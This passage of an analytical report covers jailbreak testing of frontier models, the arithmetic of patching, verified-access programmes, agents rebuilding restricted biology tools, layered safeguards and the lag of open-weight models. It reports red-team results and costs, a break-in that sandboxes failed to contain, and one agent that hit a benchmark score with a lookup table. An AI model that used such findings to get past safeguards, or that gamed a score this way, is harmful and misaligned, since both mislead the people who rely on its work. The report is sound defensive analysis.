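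None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so by the sample-size rule for clean tests, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. The 500 expert-guided attacks also all failed, which gives a limit of about 0.6% for attacks of that kind. But Timm and colleagues calculate that their components can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random sample represented these combinations evenly, a 0.3% success rate would still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

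The $14,000 figure is also a lower limit. It estimates the least an attacker would probably have to spend, given that the test found no jailbreaks. Doubling the number of tests without finding one would roughly double the figure, even if the model stayed the same. The results therefore show that Fable 5 was much harder to break than Grok 4.5 by this method, but not that a jailbreak of Fable 5 costs $14,000.

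The researchers also excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the model's responses and adjusts. These are generally more powerful, and the government institutes had used an automated version to produce a universal jailbreak. On the weaker models, expert guidance alone raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also raised the average success rate of attacks on the two stronger models, but produced no universal jailbreak of either. This is some evidence that the stronger models would resist both careless and moderately skilled attackers.

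### GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's September tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests with the classifiers off, so they measure the main model's own refusals, not what a user of either product could obtain.

The comparison also exaggerates the progress. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly on them. Attacks written to defeat Astra would presumably succeed more often. But some of the progress must be real, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns.

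OpenAI then attacked the whole system with its classifiers on. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for these. One measured part of this automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. That figure excludes computing for the attacking models, so it can't be compared with the more than 700,000 hours OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6.

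Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's strict criteria. A jailbreak had both to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and to leave the model capable enough to do the work. The second requirement makes sense because a trick that gets past a classifier but leaves the model confused is of little use to an attacker. The testers could see which stage of the system had blocked them, which should have made their task easier than an outsider's.

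SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent Astra's protected version both harmless requests and requests it thought the system should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the latter, up from 66.2% for Sol, so the share that got through roughly halved. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%, so part of Astra's extra protection in biology came from refusing more in general.

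The test of Astra that AISI published on 28 September examined the model's own attacks on outside targets and not its resistance to jailbreaks.

### Comparing the results

Set side by side, the main results look like steady progress.

| Date | Tester and system | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | UK AISI, first unnamed system | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| Six months later | UK AISI, second unnamed system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
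| February 2026 | AISI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Up to 200 attempts per request | Success on 77.8% of requests |
| June 2026 | Bounty participants, Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | 0DIN, Fable 5 | Unfinished run of known attacks | 11 working jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | Timm and colleagues, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 attacks on each | No universal jailbreak |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 200,000 GPU hours in one part of the search | New jailbreaks, then mitigations |

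The figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours are the time that an expert took to succeed, while the figure of more than 1,000 hours is the total time that many people spent without succeeding, so it can't be compared directly with the first two. If 200 people had each worked for five hours, they would have put in 1,000 hours, but nobody would have worked for the seven hours that AISI's expert needed for the second system.

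A more favourable assumption is that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever does it. If λ is the expected number of discoveries per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 0.003, so the result would show with 95% confidence that a discovery takes at least about 330 hours on average, nearly 50 times AISI's 7 hours. The true improvement could be much smaller, because an expert who learns from failed attempts has a better chance in the seventh hour than in the first.

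Other results are reported in dollars or GPU hours, which can't be converted into each other. FAR.AI's dollar costs are for an attacker who already has its toolkit and never learns from a failure. OpenAI's GPU hours are for a search with access to the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. Jailbreak counts also depend on how a jailbreak is defined. For Opus 4.8, 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks, while FAR.AI found no universal ones.

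By each of these measures, the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to break than earlier or less protected ones, over a period when the companies' models became far more dangerous. This is good evidence that robustness can keep up with capability when a company spends heavily on safeguards. The evidence is weaker on the most important figure, how long a patient expert would need to break Fable 5.2 or Astra today.

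### Whether patching can outpace discovery

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect attackers to keep finding jailbreaks, so a great deal depends on how quickly they can close them. Suppose attackers discover *a* serious jailbreaks a month and each stays open for *d* months. On average, *a* × *d* jailbreaks are then open at any time. If discoveries come at random, the share of the time with none open is

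e^(−ad)

If attackers find two jailbreaks a month and the provider takes 18 days to close each one (the time from the June order to its lifting), an average of 1.2 jailbreaks are open at once, and none are open about 30% of the time. If stronger AI helps attackers find four times as many, the provider has to close each one in four and a half days to keep the average at 1.2.

Stronger AI helps providers write new training data, retrain classifiers and test the result, so a repair time of a few days seems achievable. But *d* also includes the time before the provider learns that the jailbreak exists. Amazon's researchers wrote a report in June, but a criminal would keep a jailbreak secret, and faster retraining doesn't help until the provider knows about it. Bounties, stored traffic and the provider's own searches are the ways to shorten this delay.

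Searching ahead of attackers has its own arithmetic. Suppose a system contains *n* serious jailbreaks, and the provider searches *D* times as effectively as all its attackers together. The provider finds any one of them first with probability D / (D + 1), and if the searches are independent, it finds all of them first with probability

(D / (D + 1))^n

If a provider searches for jailbreaks nine times as effectively as attackers do, it has about a 35% chance of finding all of 10 jailbreaks before they do, but only about a 0.5% chance of finding all of 50 first. If it searches 99 times as effectively, the chances rise to about 90% and 61%. Giving both sides the same better tools doesn't change the provider's relative advantage. The provider does better if it can increase that advantage or reduce the number of jailbreaks.

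Providers have advantages in raising *D*. They can read the main model's reasoning, test safeguards before release and attack them with their own unreleased models. Attackers who rely on downloadable models use AI that is four to eight months behind the frontier, according to external estimates cited by UK AISI. They could narrow this gap by jailbreaking another company's frontier model, which cost only $58 in the case of Grok 4.5.

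Reducing *n* depends on repairs that stop whole families of attacks. Anthropic's June classifier targeted one technique, and the 99% figure doesn't measure its performance on others. OpenAI's training seems to have had a broader effect, since Astra resisted attackers it had not trained against. But a stronger main model may also have new weaknesses, so *n* can rise with each release.

Views on whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage have shifted. Davies argues that attack and defence evolve together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against determined misuse. FAR.AI's clean results for two companies are a reason for somewhat more hope.

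Keeping ahead of attackers also takes staff and users' tolerance of false positives. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It can't do that for every release, so AI will have to take over more of the work. If every repair added false positives, as the June one did, a safeguard could become steadily harder to use. But the fall in Fable's blocks by November suggests that Anthropic could recover at least some of the lost usability.

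UK AISI describes strong safeguards as an "adaptation buffer" that gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread. If unprotected models catch up within four to eight months, a safeguard on today's capabilities has to last only about that long. By then the provider will have released a stronger model, and will have to repeat much of the work of attacking and retraining its safeguards to protect the new capabilities.

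## Verified access and the other layers around the classifier

A penetration tester and an intruder can send the same request, so the provider has to know something about the sender to tell them apart. Under verified access, users prove who they are and what work they do, and the provider then relaxes some of the main model's safeguards for them.

### What knowing the user changes

Bayes' rule shows how much this helps. The odds that a verified sender is malicious are

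odds before × (chance that a malicious sender writes this ÷ chance that a legitimate one does) × (share of malicious senders who pass vetting ÷ share of legitimate ones who pass)

If malicious and other senders write the same words, the first ratio is 1 and the provider learns nothing from the text. Suppose 1 in 1,000 anonymous senders of a request is malicious, and vetting turns away 99% of the malicious senders and 5% of the others. The second ratio is then 0.01 / 0.95, and about 1 in 95,000 verified senders is malicious.

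In the invented example comparing fallback models, the older fallback was the best choice for a request with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the main model was the best choice when that chance was below 0.014%. Vetting lowers the chance to about 0.001%, so the provider should let the main model answer.

The calculation assumes that applicants resemble the people who send the request anonymously, but attackers have a strong reason to apply. If 1 in 100 applicants is malicious, the same vetting leaves about 1 malicious person in every 10,000 approved, or 0.01%, which is only just low enough.

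It also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. Unlike a teenager, a foreign intelligence service can set up a real company with certified staff. If the 1% of attackers who pass would have done half of all the harm, blocking the other 99% only halves the harm.

### What the programmes offer

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. It offered identity checks for users who had lost access to the main model, and an invitation-only programme for security teams that needed more capable or more permissive models. It also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI has another access programme called Daybreak. On 5 November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, its latest specialist security model.

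Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
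| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models. In April, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to a small group of companies. By November, freelance bug hunters with a paid plan and a passport could apply for access to the latest one.

The tiers mainly expand access to the high-risk dual-use category. Every tier still prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, and any request that states a malicious purpose. The safeguards may still block approved users' permitted work while Anthropic refines them.

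Verification in cybersecurity doesn't apply to biology, where Anthropic's safeguards stay on in all three tiers. Biologists need separate verification through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also vets users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

Some access to AI models for biological work goes to institutions that governments already know. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI will give the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and that Anthropic will also provide access to its models. A national laboratory is easy to vet, but small university groups that work on the same viruses are harder to vet, and there are many more of them.

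### Whether vetting can keep up

One review covers everything the user does afterwards, so the work of vetting grows with the number of people who have a reason to apply rather than the number of requests. How many people have a reason to apply depends partly on the classifier. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for developers who do security-adjacent work as well as for security staff. If a stronger main model leads the provider to widen its safety margin, the classifier will block more ordinary developers, and they will apply too. Each new dangerous field may also need its own programme, with reviewers who understand the work.

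In 2026, Anthropic said that Red Team reviews were already taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Specialized Access takes even longer because Anthropic examines each organisation in depth with the US government. Even a two-day wait is too long for a company that discovers an intruder before it has applied, which is the situation Bianco worries about.

Vetting checks a person, but the provider then trusts an account, which can be stolen. Suppose 100,000 users are verified and one of them is malicious. If thieves control 1 in 10,000 of the accounts, they add ten attackers, and most of the remaining danger comes from theft. This is why so many of Anthropic's conditions concern account security. Members must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for three or four days on average. Defense Access bans long-lived keys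 from 15 December 2026.

Access can also spread inside an organisation or to its customers. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to every user, including people Anthropic never checked. The higher tiers have seat limits, and an organisation using the API that exceeds its limit loses access everywhere until it is back under the limit. A security firm needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients. If it offers this as a managed service, clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

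These rules favour large, established organisations. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, statement of work or client reference. The accepted accreditations include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. Firms elsewhere can qualify in other ways, such as by having recently been credited with reporting a vulnerability. But a foreign power company may be reluctant to have the US government help decide whether it can test its own grid.

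Stricter vetting doesn't necessarily make each verified user less likely to be malicious. Suppose a new rule halves the share of attackers who pass, from 1% to 0.5%, and also halves the share of legitimate applicants who pass. The ratio between the two pass rates stays the same, so by Bayes' rule a verified user is exactly as likely to be malicious as before, and half of the defenders who would have passed lose access to the tool. A good rule requires something that attackers find much harder to produce than defenders do, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws.

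### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Restricting access to a tool is useful only if people can't easily build it themselves. Specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, are a good test of this because their developers may withhold the code but still publish a paper. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access to such tools and argue that it also gives developers a basis for overseeing their use. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could undermine access restrictions by helping people modify harmful tools or build their own.

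*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio, tested the idea in October 2026 by having four AI agents try to rebuild a published tool without internet access. The agents had the tool's training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers then scored each rebuilt tool on one of the original's functions, as a percentage of the original's score.

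| Tool | Best average score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecular design tool | 100.7% (Claude Opus 5) | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% (Claude Opus 5) | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

Giving agents only the abstract instead of the full paper made little difference. Opus 5 averaged 101.0% on ProteinMPNN from the abstract alone, and across all four agents the full paper raised the average only from 84.5% to 92.2%. On the closed-source tool, every agent roughly matched the original whether it had the abstract or the full paper. An agent could reproduce the tested function for about the price of a lunch, even though the tool's developers had kept the code private.

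The models did not successfully reproduce RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but its structures almost entirely lacked a common feature of natural proteins. The twelve-hour limit may have been too short, since the original training code scored zero under it.

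These results are weaker evidence about dangerous tools than the high scores imply. A score above 100% means that an agent optimised hard for one measure, and the rebuilt programs may lack many of the originals' functions. The agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, since an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. The check flagged only 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool, so memory probably doesn't explain that result. Every agent also received the tool's training data, which someone working alone would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest looking further at controls on data.

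The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5 but met refusals. Opus 5, which Anthropic recommends as the fallback for Fable's blocked biology requests, was the best of the four agents at rebuilding the two simpler tools. This shows that a fallback model that answers biology questions safely may still be able to build a tool that answers other ones. It doesn't show that Opus 5 is an unsafe fallback, because the tested functions are ordinary protein and drug design. Kimi K3 averaged 92.0% on ProteinMPNN when given the paper, and no provider can restrict access to it because it is an open-weight model.

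### The other layers

GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups current practices into three levels. The first, post-training and training-data filtering, acts on the model itself. The second, monitoring and access control, acts on how people use it. The third, pre-release evaluations, informs decisions about whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs. A routing classifier belongs to the second level and is used alongside practices from the other two.

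Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it and no prompt can extract it. But vetted users can't get that knowledge from the model either. AISI tested filtering on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. That weakness matters most when people can download the model and continue training it.

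Refusal training, part of post-training, teaches the main model to decline harmful requests itself. It needs no separate system, but a refusal is based on the same conversation the classifier reads.

Offline detection, which looks for patterns in stored traffic, reduces harm only if the provider acts on what it finds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, its policy on users who may commit violence, describes disabling the account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. Verification makes bans more effective because an account that required a passport is much harder to replace than one that can be opened in a minute.

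A provider also needs layers around its own use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxes alone couldn't contain its most capable models. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

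### When layers multiply

If layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. Suppose that the main model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the classifier catches 95%, and offline detection stops 80% of attackers before they do serious damage. Then

10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%

of attacks succeed. Three mediocre layers give better protection than any single layer that a provider has managed to build.

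Now suppose that the same 1% of attacks always evades all three layers, while each layer's overall miss rate stays the same. About 1.1% of attacks then succeed, eleven times as many as when the layers fail independently. With independent failures, a fourth layer that stopped 90% of attacks would cut the success rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the fourth layer also missed that same 1%, the success rate would stay above 1%. Past a certain point, a provider gains more from a layer that catches attacks the others miss than from another effective layer that misses the same ones.

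Refusals and classifiers probably share a lot of blind spots. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of cyber jailbreaks, and the safeguards on GPT-5.6 missed 19.4% of difficult cyber cases. Multiplying the two gives 1.6%. But the requests that a model fails to refuse tend to be the ones that look legitimate, and those are the hardest for a classifier too. The real figure for the two layers together could easily be several times higher. (The two tests also used different models and different requests.)

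Layers that use different evidence are more likely to fail independently. An identity check doesn't depend on how cleverly someone words a prompt. Physical controls don't depend on the AI provider. For example, screening orders for dangerous materials works equally well whether the buyer got the recipe from Fable, another company's model or a textbook. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND recommends combining restrictions on access with precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response.

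Verified access needs separate treatment because it replaces one barrier with another. Once a user passes vetting, the provider relaxes the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of attackers who use ordinary accounts, and vetting misses 1% of those who apply. An attacker who can try both has about a 6% chance of getting through. A stolen verified account is worse, because it relaxes the classifier and also makes the activity look normal to a reviewer.

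Anthropic deals with this partly by keeping other safeguards on for verified users. The programme normally requires them to let Anthropic retain data to monitor for misuse. Organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can join for internal use without data retention, which removes some of that protection.

### Models outside the gate

A router protects only its own provider's models. An attacker whom Fable diverts can try a competitor with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI's tests in July found enormous differences between companies. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because the developer can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy can run it privately, remove its safeguards and share it.

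In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

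GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on the short tasks. So the first routing safeguard withheld a level of skill on such tasks that attackers could download about four months later.

The lag varies by skill. Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the frontier. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. When the testers asked it to develop exploits for 41 known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. An open model may therefore first succeed at a task soon after frontier models do, but take much longer to become reliable at it.

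AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In December, Haigh attributed to AISI a more recent figure of four to six months, which suggests that the gap had not widened much.

Distillation could shorten it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks. A routing classifier is poorly suited to stopping this because each answer is harmless on its own. OpenAI has concentrated on hiding the main model's internal reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. In its own automated tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract that reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

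A gate therefore has to protect any one capability for only a few months, but there is always a lead to protect. If the lag stays at four to seven months and the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, frontier models will always be able to complete tasks two to three and a half times as long as the models behind them can.

The lead is most valuable if defenders use it, so slow vetting reduces its value. With a four-month lead, a security firm that waits two weeks for approval loses about an eighth of it, and one that waits two months loses half.

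Defenders may have a harder time in biology. AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But a software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than seven months.
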